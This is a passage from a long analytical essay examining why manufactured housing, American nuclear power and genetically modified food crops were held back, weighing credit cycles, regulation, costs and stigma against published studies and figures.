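Potter attributes the collapses to credit. In the early 1970s lenders competed for mobile home loans because the returns looked high, and they stopped checking borrowers carefully. Many of those borrowers lost their jobs in the recession. In the first half of 1975 lenders were repossessing 10,000 to 20,000 homes a month, equivalent to almost half or more of that year's new shipments. Repossessed homes competed with new ones, while lenders left the business or tightened their terms.

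Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. Factories have high fixed costs, so a slump might have destroyed capacity that was slow to return. But makers of other prefabricated houses also had factories, and by 1976 they were again shipping over 250,000 units a year. Mobile home buyers had lower incomes and suffered more from unemployment, which might also explain the fall in sales, and sales of the smallest, cheapest homes did fall most. But in the recession of the early 1980s, manufactured homes lost fewer sales than site-built houses, because some people who could no longer afford a site-built house bought a manufactured home instead.

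The credit cycle repeated in the 1990s. Between 1993 and 1998 lenders rushed in, waived documents and in some cases falsified applications. Herbert and colleagues report that loans made between 1995 and 2002 had default rates of 30 to 54 percent by 2007. At least eight major lenders left the industry in 2002, and Conseco, the largest, went bankrupt. The number of manufacturers fell from 88 to fewer than 44 by 2014. The HUD Code can't have caused this second crash, because it was already more than twenty years old.

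Credit explains the swings in shipments better than it explains the low level between them. Loans that should never have been made paid for part of the 580,000, so that was never a realistic baseline. But house prices rose sharply in the late 2010s, and lenders had had more than a decade to return with better terms. Shipments still only just passed 100,000 in 2021, so something else keeps lenders or buyers away.

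Potter found no effect of zoning. In 2011 HUD published an index of how permissive each state's rules were toward manufactured homes. States that scored higher built no more of them, and if anything fewer. Arkansas required towns to allow manufactured homes in at least one district in 2003, and Washington required towns to regulate them like site-built houses in 2004. Neither change had a noticeable lasting effect on shipments. California has some of the most permissive rules in the country, but in 2022 manufactured homes made up less than 4 percent of its housing starts, against about 7.5 percent nationally.

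These comparisons are weaker than they look. California's expensive land shrinks the proportional saving from a factory-built home, and the cost study found a smaller proportional saving on the West Coast even before land was counted. Washington and Arkansas changed their laws just as lenders were abandoning the industry, and the national housing crash followed. When a town began allowing manufactured homes in 2004, many would-be buyers couldn't get loans. Washington is still hard to explain if zoning rules were the obstacle, because few more people bought manufactured homes there after zoning became equal, even though mortgages finance nearly all such sales in the state.

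### How much of it is stigma?

In their review of the barriers, Herbert and colleagues call the belief that these homes are inferior perhaps the industry's most fundamental challenge. Whether the evidence supports that belief depends on what is compared. Several studies have found little difference between the HUD Code and local building codes, or in how long the homes last, and one found that manufactured and site-built homes depreciate at the same rate. But Furman Center's *Manufactured housing is a good source of unsubsidized affordable housing* concludes that the average manufactured home is materially less durable than the average site-built one, though the best manufactured homes come close to the site-built average.

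Both groups of studies can be right, because the first compares standards or similar houses and the second compares what people actually buy at very different prices. Neighbours judge by the homes they see, which are mostly cheap and often old. Energy use is a measurable defect. In 2015 manufactured homes used about 35 percent more energy per square foot than detached houses, though smaller houses of any kind tend to use more per square foot. So some of the bad reputation is a fair judgement of the average product, and it becomes stigma when people apply it to a good manufactured home.

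Many people believe that manufactured homes lose value like cars, which is roughly accurate for homes on rented land but wrong for homes on land their owners also own. When the owner has the land, prices rise at nearly the same rate as for site-built houses, though they vary more. A Federal Housing Finance Agency index for 1995 to 2018 shows broadly similar price trends for the two, with a deeper fall for manufactured homes after the housing crash. On rented land, the home generally loses value, as all structures do, because most of the gain on an ordinary house comes from the land. Only 46 percent of households in manufactured homes own both the home and the land.

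Neighbours' objections are the clearest sign of stigma, because neighbours don't have to live in the house. In the early 1970s, according to a planners' survey, residents in 80 percent of communities wanted to keep mobile homes out. Prejudice doesn't fully explain this, since residents may have feared for the value of their own homes, and fires were a real problem then. Fire deaths fell after 1976 and zoning loosened, which suggests that some of the objection was about safety.

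The homes' reputation also affects buyers through lenders. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modernizing Manufactured Home Financing* (2024) found that perceptions of low quality from earlier decades make it harder for lenders to justify a manufactured home lending business or attract investors. As a result, even buyers who don't care about the stigma may pay higher interest rates.

CrossMod, a manufactured home designed to look conventional, gives a rough idea of what it costs to avoid the stigma. A double-section manufactured home saves $74,005 over its site-built equivalent, while a CrossMod of the same size saves $53,560 over a site-built house with a garage. Looking conventional therefore uses up about $20,000, more than a quarter of the saving. CrossMod also qualifies for special mortgages whose appraisers compare it with site-built houses. For *Overcoming Barriers to Manufactured Housing*, Herbert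 and Reed (2024) looked for developers who were taking manufactured homes into new markets. Most of their five cases featured CrossMod, including a plan for about 240 homes in Hagerstown, Maryland. They found no developers committed to the traditional type, though they warn that their contacts were limited. If that pattern is general, people who put their own money into manufactured homes expect the traditional type to meet resistance.

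None of this puts a price on stigma separately from the quality, land and credit problems that come with it.

### The 2026 test

The *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, which became law on July 11, 2026, removed one barrier by dropping the permanent chassis from the legal definition of a manufactured home. It also raised the limits on federally insured loans for homes without land, to $106,405 for a single-section home and $195,322 for a larger one, and allowed terms of up to thirty years. Larger loans may not be enough to bring lenders back. Pew found in 2024 that the same loan programme had not recovered after HUD updated its rules on loan size.

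Removing the chassis would bring a useful but modest saving. If Bernhardt's 12 percent figure still holds and applies to the factory price, the cost of a double-section home would fall from 60 percent of the site-built cost to about 55 percent. The change might matter more for design, because homes could sit lower or over a basement, and builders could stack sections more easily.

Factories can't leave out the steel chassis yet. HUD's *Next Generation Manufactured Housing Action Plan* lists seven actions, and the first that affect the chassis are new rules for construction, foundations and installation. HUD also plans to write a national code for factory-built apartment buildings with five or more units and to help modular manufacturers who want to enter the federal system. If it does, some of the firms that objected to blurring the distinction between manufactured and modular homes might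 benefit.

Each state has a year from the Act, or two years if its legislature meets every other year, to certify that it treats homes without a chassis the same as homes with one in matters such as title, tax, insurance and finance. A state that doesn't certify must ban chassis-free homes that its own law doesn't recognise as manufactured homes. In *The success of the new federal housing law now rests on states*, the Institute for Progress expects that most states will have to amend their statutes, because many of them define a manufactured home by its chassis. North Carolina has already done so in its *Regulatory Reform Act of 2026*, which ties the state's definition to the federal one.

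The Act requires equal treatment only between manufactured homes with a chassis and those without one. A town that keeps both off its residential streets still complies, and the League of Minnesota Cities' *Federal Update* notes approvingly that the Act overrides no local government. The Act also requires a distinct label for homes without a chassis, so Potter's argument that towns can discriminate on paperwork alone will apply to homes that look exactly like their neighbours.

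States will probably certify at different times, so researchers will be able to compare shipments in early and late states. The higher loan limits apply in every state, so they shouldn't distort the comparison much. If the chassis mattered as much as Schmitz believes, sales should rise much more in the early states than in the late ones. If Potter is right, they should rise a little, in line with the lower cost. Neither result would show how much zoning matters, because local bans will stay in force in both groups unless states limit them, as Kentucky and New Hampshire have begun to do.

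## Did regulation stall nuclear power, or did its costs?

Nuclear power is an awkward example of a cheap technology held back by its reputation, because it never had low status. Governments and scientists were proud of it in the 1950s, and large electric utilities bought it. Households can't tell which power station their electricity came from, so nobody loses standing by using nuclear power. Many people suspect it is harmful, but they act on this as neighbours and voters rather than as customers.

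New American reactors also don't meet the cost condition for confinement, because they stopped being cheap. People have argued for decades about how much regulators are to blame for the rise in cost.

### From cheap to expensive

Engineers compare power stations by overnight cost, which is the cost of construction without interest, as if the plant were built in one night, usually given per kilowatt of capacity. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) reports that American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, and that plants begun ten years later cost nine times that much. An estimate made shortly before the completion of Vogtle 3 and 4, two recent reactors in Georgia, put them at about $6,000 on the same measure. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts the full bill for the two reactors, including interest,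 at about $35 billion, or roughly $15,700 per kilowatt.

Construction accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, because a reactor uses very little fuel. Electricity from an existing plant is therefore much cheaper than electricity from a new one. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites 2020 estimates by the investment bank Lazard, which put electricity from a new reactor at $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour over the plant's life, compared with $44 to $73 for new gas plants and $26 to $54 for onshore wind. Keeping an existing reactor running cost $29 per megawatt-hour.

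No American reactor whose construction began after 1978 entered service until Vogtle 3 did in 2023. Reactors still supply about a fifth of American electricity, but their output has barely changed since 2006. China generated almost no nuclear electricity in the early 1990s, but by 2025 it generated 62 percent as much as the United States, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

The cost of building nuclear plants differs greatly between countries. MIT Climate Portal reports that China, South Korea, India and Russia consistently build them for under $3,000 per kilowatt, and Latitude Media gives an overnight cost of about $2,200 per kilowatt for South Korea. South Korea is the only country where costs seem to have fallen steadily. But its figures come from its utility and have not been independently audited, and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts suggests that weaker checks may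 explain some of the savings.

France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, under a plan the government announced without parliamentary debate. Reactors now supply about 70 percent of its electricity, yet each new class of reactor cost more than the last. Costs rose in most countries that built reactors, so American institutions alone can't explain the increases.

### How a new rule raises the bill

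The number of official American guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many of the new requirements applied to plants that were already half built. IFP gives the example of a pipe that has to pass through a steel beam. If the designers know this in advance, they include a hole in the beam's design. If the factory has already made the beam, workers have to cut and reinforce it on site. If the beam can't take a hole, engineers have to redesign the piping, which disrupts other work in progress. The site could have 5,000 workers, and some of them have nothing to do in the meantime.

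A 1980 study found that craft workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 to crowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 to redoing work. Because nobody could predict what the job would involve, owners often agreed to pay contractors their costs plus a fee, which gave the contractors little reason to economise.

Safety rules also require paperwork. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, the builders documented the wire reel, the manufacturing test and the installation crew for each safety-related circuit. When two components were in each other's way, an engineer had to evaluate the conflict and approve a new drawing before anyone could move them. This took days or weeks, and it happened thousands of times. By one estimate, quality control makes up 23 percent of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 percent of the cost of structural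 steel. Many manufacturers don't bother to meet the paperwork requirements, so the few that do face less competition and can charge more.

All of this takes time, during which the owner pays interest on money already spent. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of 100, the builders spend it evenly, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The plant costs about 128 by the time it opens if construction takes five years, and about 167 if it takes ten. If rework also raises the overnight cost by half, the ten-year total is about 251, nearly double that of the five-year plant. Interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun a decade later, partly because interest rates were high in that period.

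Critics call this process the regulatory ratchet, because requirements tighten when someone discovers a new way for a reactor to fail and rarely loosen afterwards. Some of the discoveries were important. Designers had not allowed for earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Analysts had thought a meltdown extremely unlikely, yet the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial one in 1979, when the industry had relatively little operating experience.

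But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, takes the blame for an accident and gets little credit for cheap electricity, so it has little reason to drop a rule that proves unnecessary. AI Impacts thinks these incentives may explain why the rules tightened, but also considers it possible that opponents of nuclear power pushed for stricter rules to stop construction.

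Critics of nuclear regulation most often cite the requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. A plant that already meets the legal dose limit must still reduce doses if it reasonably can. Because "reasonably" has no fixed meaning, an operator can never be sure it has done enough.

### What the cost accounts show

Forecasters usually assume that each plant of a given design will be cheaper than the one before. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, using the overnight costs of 107 American plants, which exclude interest during construction. A common guideline is that costs fall by 6 percent each time total capacity doubles. In this sample they rose by 115 percent per doubling, or roughly tenfold for an eightfold increase in capacity. Costs also rose within each of the four most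 widely built reactor designs. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth.

These figures don't prove that builders got worse with practice. Later plants also had to meet newer rules, and plants with the same reactor could differ in other ways.

Eash-Gates and colleagues used detailed accounts for one type of plant, whose reactor design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, to calculate how much each of 61 items contributed to the increase in cost. Indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the increase. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. They exclude the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself.

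Indirect costs are not the same as regulatory costs. The 1988 edition of the database that supplied the accounts listed the rapid spread of safety rules and companies' reactions to them as causes. It also listed constantly changing designs, too little time between engineering and construction, and low worker morale. It gave no percentages for these causes.

The best-known estimate of regulation's share comes from an analysis of the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled that cost from the amount of material, its price, wages, and how fast workers installed it, then matched each change to a likely cause. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety requirements that directly interfered with the work, such as on-site inspections.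 They attributed about 40 percent to declining performance that no rule had directly required, and the remaining 30 percent to research and development, including a new design with a much thicker steel shell.

IFP reports this result as regulation causing at least 30 percent of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988. But the estimate covers only one building, over a longer period, and that building's direct costs were 3 to 4 percent of the plant's cost. Regulation's share could be larger than the estimate, since safety also influenced the new design and may have slowed workers indirectly. It could be smaller in parts of the plant that matter less for safety.

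### Regulators or managers?

*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours nuclear power, blames regulation for the rise in reactor costs. In its account, costs jumped twice, each time after regulators added requirements. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that reactor licensing had to include full environmental reviews, and licensing stopped for about two years while regulators rewrote their standards. Reactors completed under the new standards cost about 25 percent more and took over two years longer. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC paused licensing again and imposed hundreds of new requirements. The median reactor that was under construction during the accident and opened later cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones.

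A steady rise in wages or steel prices wouldn't produce jumps at those moments, so the timing is good evidence that regulation mattered. But the two jumps multiplied together raise costs about three and a half times, which leaves much of the ninefold increase unexplained. The second jump also coincided with a recession, high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand, which gave utilities reasons to delay projects whatever the NRC did. The Breakthrough Institute accepts that there were several causes. One is that state regulators let utilities recover their costs from customers, so utilities and their suppliers had little reason to keep costs down.

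Other researchers put more of the blame on the people running the projects. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two cost models for reactors of the same size and type entering service in 1987. The well-run project has an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and takes six years to build, while the median project has an overnight cost of $2.53 billion and takes just over eight years. The paper attributes 41 percent of the cost difference, including interest, to design and management, 26 percent to construction subcontractors, 22 percent to the regulator and 11 percent to equipment suppliers.

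These shares depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If the subcontractors are somewhat less competent than the model assumes, their share rises from 26 to 38 percent. The model also attributes all rework caused by incomplete designs to the regulator, although owners can choose to start building before the design is finished.

More importantly, both of the 1987 plants had to comply with the rules of 1987, so comparing them shows why one project went worse than the other but not how much the rules added to the cost of both. The well-run plant cost about $1,270 per kilowatt, or more than $2,000 in 2010 dollars, which is at least twice the cost of a plant begun in the late 1960s. If the project was well run, poor management can't explain much of that doubling. The median plant cost 74 percent more than the well-run one.

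Regulation probably explains much of the rise in what even a competent builder had to spend, and poor management explains much of why typical builders spent more than competent ones. The two causes overlap, because constantly changing rules make any project harder to manage.

### Accidents, referendums and bans

American utilities had stopped starting new reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, so fear after the accident can't explain why they stopped. The roughly two million people living within fifty miles received an average dose of about 2 millirem, a fraction of that from a chest X-ray, and long-term studies found no detectable effect on health. The accident hurt the industry mainly by prompting new requirements, which made the plants still under construction far more expensive.

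American opponents of nuclear power had blocked individual plants since the early 1960s, when local protests ended the Bodega Bay project, but they never won a national ban, as opponents in some other countries did. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, 70 to 80 percent of Italian voters opposed nuclear power on each of three referendum questions, and Italy closed all its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, after the Fukushima meltdowns.

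Germany's response to the Fukushima accident is the closest example in nuclear power of a cheap technology losing because people fear it. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation in the accident. Angela Merkel's government nevertheless decided to close reactors that were already built and cheap to run, and the last ones shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which estimated that closing about half of these plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit, from avoided waste and accident risk, was $0.2 billion a year.

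Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Georgia and Uruguay also had laws against nuclear power in 2023. But Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025.

By measured harm, people should fear coal much more than nuclear power. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, against 0.03 for nuclear. People in France had heard about the same accidents as people in Germany and Italy, and there were large protests in France too. But public fear had more effect in Italy, where voters could block reactors, than in France, where the government had committed itself to them before Chernobyl and never put the question to a vote.

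### The liability cap and the Navy

In the 1950s, fear of lawsuits threatened to stop the American nuclear industry before it began. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, and companies didn't want to build plants without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability to the public at $560 million and had the government cover most of it. Congress later moved that cost to the reactor owners, who must all contribute after a serious accident at any plant. The combined coverage is now about $16 billion, and in 2024 Congress extended the system to 2065.

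The Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability was in place throughout the years when costs rose and construction stopped, so the cap wasn't enough to keep the industry growing. Utilities might have built few reactors without it, but it doesn't protect owners from the risks that ruined most projects. Insurers paid about $70 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, while the cleanup of the damaged reactor, which the Act does not cover, cost about $1 billion. The Act also doesn't help a utility whose plant takes twice as long to build as planned.

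The US Navy went on building reactors through the same decades and now has about eighty nuclear-powered ships and submarines. The NRC does not license their reactors. A joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department controls the reactors' design, construction and operation, and sets its own strict safety standards. The Navy's experience shows that Americans could keep building reactors after Three Mile Island, but it doesn't show that freedom from the NRC was the reason. The Navy orders many copies of a few designs and pays for them from its budget, so it doesn't build up interest on loans. It also values a submarine that can stay submerged for months, which no cheaper engine can do, whereas a utility can buy a gas plant instead of a reactor.

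### The rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to revise all its regulations and issue the final versions within eighteen months. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives the deadline as November 23, 2026.

The most disputed change is ending ALARA, which the NRC proposed on July 1, 2026. The dose limits would stay at 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 for workers, but a "graded approach" would replace ALARA and require more protective measures as doses approached the limits. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the NRC considered clarifying the word "reasonable" instead but decided that this would not end the arguments. The deadline has passed, and the change still appears to be only a proposal.

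*As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the objections to the plan. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that ALARA already allows operators to weigh costs and that the NRC should improve it. He also points to a proposal to raise the standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, likes parts of the plan but is concerned about the limit for workers. International guidelines recommend an average of 2,000 millirem a year. The American limit is higher, but it has mattered little because ALARA kept actual doses well below it. It would matter more without ALARA. The NRC expects doses to stay low anyway, partly because working in areas with more radiation is slow and expensive.

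Several smaller changes are further along. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule for reactor designs that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already authorised and tested. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. A company can use the government's test results in its application for a commercial licence, but must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain any differences in design, site or hazards. The rule partly opens a route from the military's separate system into the civilian one. Another rule is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year. In November the NRC announced that its independent safety committee would concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues.

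Most of these changes shorten the period before construction starts, but costs rose most during construction. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing large reactors and more benefit for companies designing small ones. Stable rules might save builders more than lenient ones, since so much of the rework came from changes partway through construction, and rules being completely revised in eighteen months are not yet stable. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that automated construction or stronger materials could also cut the direct cost of a modern containment building by 34 to 37 percent, which would still leave it more expensive than in 1976.

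Even large savings might not make nuclear power cheaper than gas, its main rival. AI Impacts starts from $150 per megawatt-hour for a new American plant, of which about $120 is construction. If American builders could match South Korea, where construction costs about a quarter as much, the total would fall to $60. That is less than coal costs, but within the $40 to $70 range for gas. Jack Devanney, who blames regulation for the industry's failure, thinks $30 to $40 is possible under better rules. That would undercut gas, but nobody can check his estimate until someone builds a plant under those rules.

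## Why are genetically modified crops grown mainly for feed, fibre and fuel?

Genetically modified crops have kept their cost advantage, unlike American nuclear plants. Most farmers who are free to plant them do so, but most of the harvest goes to animal feed, textiles and fuel, and people eat hardly any modified wheat or rice.

A genetically modified crop carries a gene that scientists inserted in a laboratory, often from another species. Nearly all the land under these crops is planted with herbicide-tolerant or insect-resistant varieties. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive a weedkiller that kills the other plants around them. Insect-resistant plants have a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, and make a protein that kills certain pests.

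### Who grows them and who eats them

American farmers first planted modified maize, cotton and soybeans on a commercial scale in 1996. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans rose from 17 percent of the country's soybean area in 1997 to 68 percent in 2001, according to USDA's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. USDA's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025, soybean acreage up 5%* (2026) reports that modified varieties covered 92 percent of maize land and 94 percent of upland cotton land in 2026, and that 95 percent of soybean land had herbicide-tolerant seed. Americans eat these crops mostly as oil, syrup and other refined ingredients that are hard to recognise as maize or soybeans. Modified foods eaten more or less as harvested, such as Hawaiian papaya and Bangladeshi eggplant, are small exceptions.

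European farmers grow almost no genetically modified crops. Spain has almost 70,000 hectares, about 95 percent of the European Union's modified area, and Portugal has the rest, according to *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a US government report on Spain. All of it is planted with MON810, an insect-resistant maize and the only modified crop that EU farmers may plant.

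European livestock nevertheless eat a lot of modified feed. Spain alone imports nearly six million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, almost all of it modified. The EU imported a record 11.7 million tonnes of Brazilian soybean meal in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026). The JRC, the EU's research service, estimated in 2015 that 14 member countries kept only about 8 percent of their imported soybeans and 11 percent of their soybean meal separate as unmodified.

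India has a similar divide. Its farmers grow modified cotton, but the government blocked a modified eggplant in 2010 (Genetic Literacy Project, *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked*, 2024). However, Indians do cook with oil from the modified cotton's seeds.

### What farmers gain and what shoppers gain

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies of soybeans, maize and cotton from farm surveys and field trials around the world. On average, modified crops raised yields by 22 percent, cut pesticide use by 37 percent and raised farmers' profits by 68 percent. Yields rose because the plants lose less to pests, though their yield potential is no higher. The seed costs more, but savings on spraying and weeding roughly offset this, so growing a hectare cost about 3 percent more, a difference that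 was not statistically significant. Together, the yield and cost figures imply that each tonne is about 15 percent cheaper to grow, but this is a rough estimate because they come from different sets of studies.

Insect-resistant crops raised yields by 25 percent and cut pesticide use by 42 percent. Herbicide-tolerant crops raised yields by 9 percent and did not reduce the quantity of pesticide used, though they let farmers switch to cheaper weedkillers. The estimated average gain in profits from herbicide-tolerant crops was large, but too uncertain to rule out a loss. Yield gains were also 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where pests do more damage.

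Studies in peer-reviewed journals reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than studies published elsewhere. Journals may prefer striking results, but Klümper and Qaim point out that the studies published elsewhere include campaigners' reports, not all of which meet scientific standards. Industry funding made no significant difference to the results. American farmers have also paid extra for genetically modified seed for about thirty years, which is further evidence that it benefits them.

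Shoppers gained much less than farmers. *Surplus Distribution from the Introduction of a Biotechnology Innovation* (Falck-Zepeda, Traxler and Nelson, 2000) estimated that Bt cotton produced a worldwide gain of $240 million in 1996, its first year in the United States. American farmers received 59 percent of the gain, Monsanto, which developed the gene, 21 percent, the company that bred the cotton 5 percent, and American consumers 9 percent. The split varies with the crop and the year, but the saving on food is bound to look small to shoppers. If wheat makes up 5 percent of the price of a loaf, and modified wheat is 15 percent cheaper to grow, the loaf becomes less than 1 percent cheaper even if the farmer and the seed company pass on the whole saving.

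The adoption condition is therefore easier to meet for a farmer buying seed than for a shopper buying bread. The farmer makes a large gain in profit and faces little or no stigma, while the shopper saves only a cent or two, so even a faint suspicion of harm is enough to deter them.

### The label and the supermarket

EU law requires a label on food made from modified crops, with an allowance of 0.9 percent for accidental traces. It doesn't require one on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate modified feed. Greens/EFA wants to change this, and its *Meat, animal feed and the EU's unbearable hypocrisy on GMOs* calls the missing label a "smoke screen" that some governments use to approve imports.

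In Spain, practically all the feed on sale contains modified soybeans and is labelled as such. Livestock farmers buy it anyway because they choose feed mainly on price and nutrition. Food manufacturers have mostly taken modified ingredients out of their recipes to avoid the label, and Guerrero notes that Spanish farmers now get a better price for unmodified maize of food quality. Spanish shoppers aren't especially hostile to modified food, and in surveys they worry more about pesticide residues. But the manufacturers and importers who decide what reaches the shelf could lose more from a label than they would save on ingredients.

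Farmers are similarly cautious. The Flanders region of Belgium never banned modified crops, but the Belgian edition of USDA's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025) forecasts no commercial planting there, because of EU approval rules and because farmers believe consumers would not accept the crops.

In 1996, the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling labelled purée from genetically modified tomatoes at a price about a fifth lower than ordinary purée. Bruening and Lyons (2000), in *The Case of the FLAVR SAVR Tomato*, report that shoppers bought more than 1.8 million cans by early 1999. Sales dropped after a scientist said on television in 1998 that modified potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society later judged the potato experiments flawed, but by then the supermarkets had withdrawn the purée. Shoppers were willing to buy a modified food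 at a visible discount before the scare, and they have had no chance since to show whether they still would.

### What shoppers will pay to avoid them

*A Meta-Analysis of Genetically Modified Food Valuation Studies* (Lusk et al., 2005) combined 57 estimates of how much more people would pay for unmodified food. It reported two average premiums, 42 percent and a more cautious 23 percent. Many of the estimates came from hypothetical questions, which tend to exaggerate what people would really pay.

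*Do Consumers Really Refuse to Buy Genetically Modified Food?* (Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux, 2004) describes an experiment in which people in France bid real money for food. It found that 35 percent would not buy the modified product at any price on offer, 42 percent would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23 percent didn't mind. The stigma cost therefore varies between buyers. A supermarket that switched its own-brand bread to modified wheat would save almost nothing on each loaf and might lose a third of its bread customers, so the decision not to switch is easy even though most customers would tolerate the change.

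A label may also reassure people. In July 2016 Vermont became the first American state to enforce mandatory labels on modified food, and a federal law overrode it within weeks. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes toward Genetically Engineered Food*, compared surveys in Vermont and the rest of the country before and after the change. Opposition to modified food fell by 19 percent in Vermont relative to elsewhere. They suggest a label gives people a sense of control over a risk. The surveys measured opinions, not purchases, and several large manufacturers put the Vermont label on packages nationwide, which weakens the comparison.

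Manufacturers reacted to the same Vermont law by avoiding genetically modified ingredients. Nearly all American sugar beets are modified and sugar cane is not, though the refined sugars are chemically identical. Carter and Schaefer (2019), in *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling*, found that beet sugar had sold for about the same price as cane sugar but became more than a tenth cheaper around the time of the law. Labels can therefore reassure shoppers and still push an ingredient out of food, because manufacturers choose ingredients before shoppers can respond to the label.

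### Why exporters turned down modified wheat

Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat in May 2004, when it was close to market. The United States exported about half of its wheat, and buyers in Japan and Europe had warned that they might buy elsewhere. Wisner (2003), in *Market Risks of Genetically Modified Wheat*, estimated that the country could lose 30 to 50 percent of its exports of hard red spring wheat and that the price could fall by about a third. A network of farm groups that opposed the crop published the estimate, so it may be too pessimistic. But even a much smaller risk would outweigh a saving of 15 percent.

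Farmers who never planted modified wheat would have shared the loss, because grain from many farms mixes in the same elevators, trains and ships. If an importing country has not approved a variety, its customs officers can turn away a cargo that contains traces of it. American maize exports to Spain had already collapsed from 1998. Guerrero attributes this to varieties that American farmers had begun to grow before the EU approved them. Traders switched to maize from other EU countries, Brazil and Ukraine. American sales have recovered in some recent years as approvals caught up and prices became attractive.

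Wheat also differs from maize in ways unrelated to stigma. Its genome is larger and harder to engineer, and many farmers replant seed from their own harvest, so a seed company earns less from a new trait. These differences help to explain why companies invested less in wheat, but not why Monsanto dropped a variety it had already developed.

Timing probably mattered as well. Modified soybeans covered most American soybean land by 2001, before Europe's present labelling rules took effect in 2004, and importers who needed protein for livestock had few other places to buy it. Anyone who wants unmodified soybeans now has to pay to keep them separate. Wheat was still entirely unmodified, so the cost of separation would have fallen on modified wheat. This resembles Arthur's model of lock-in, in which an early lead settles the outcome, except that modified varieties had the lead in soybeans and unmodified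 varieties had it in wheat.

Argentina has since approved HB4, a wheat from the Argentine company Bioceres that carries a sunflower gene to help it cope with drought. The approval, in 2020, was conditional on Brazil, Argentina's largest wheat customer, accepting the wheat too. Brazil allowed imports of the flour in 2021 and cultivation in 2023, and the United States cleared the crop for planting in 2024. Bioceres has reported yields about 20 percent higher in dry conditions, but that is the seller's figure, and the advantage should shrink in wetter years.

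HB4 remains a tiny part of the world's wheat, and it has not made Bioceres prosperous. La Nación's *Señales alentadoras* (2026) reports that the company returned to positive operating earnings of 0.6 million dollars at the close of its 2026 financial year, from a loss of 9.6 million. The newspaper attributes the improvement to lower spending, a restructuring and the crop nutrition business.

### Paying for contamination

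American regulators approved StarLink, an insect-resistant maize from Aventis, only as animal feed because they could not rule out that its protein caused allergies. In September 2000 campaigners found it in taco shells, and food companies recalled about 300 products. Government scientists tested people who had reported reactions and found no sign of an allergy to the protein. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1 percent of American maize land, yet *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare* (Carter and Smith, 2007) found that StarLink lowered the maize price by 6.8 percent for at least a year. In 2003 its makers agreed to pay $110 million to farmers who had grown other maize.

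LibertyLink rice had not been approved when traces of it were found in the American long-grain harvest in 2006, five years after field trials had ended. Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, and the EU demanded tests on shipments. American regulators declared the rice safe within months, but Bayer, which owned it, agreed in 2011 to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 growers.

Syngenta's Viptera maize was legal in the United States for both food and feed. Syngenta sold the seed for planting in 2011, before China had approved it, and in late 2013 Chinese officials began to reject American cargoes that contained it. Farmers who had never bought Viptera sued Syngenta, blaming it for a fall in the maize price. Syngenta argued that a huge harvest had caused the fall and that it had no duty to wait for a foreign government's approval. After losing a $218 million jury verdict in Kansas,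 it settled the claims for $1.51 billion.

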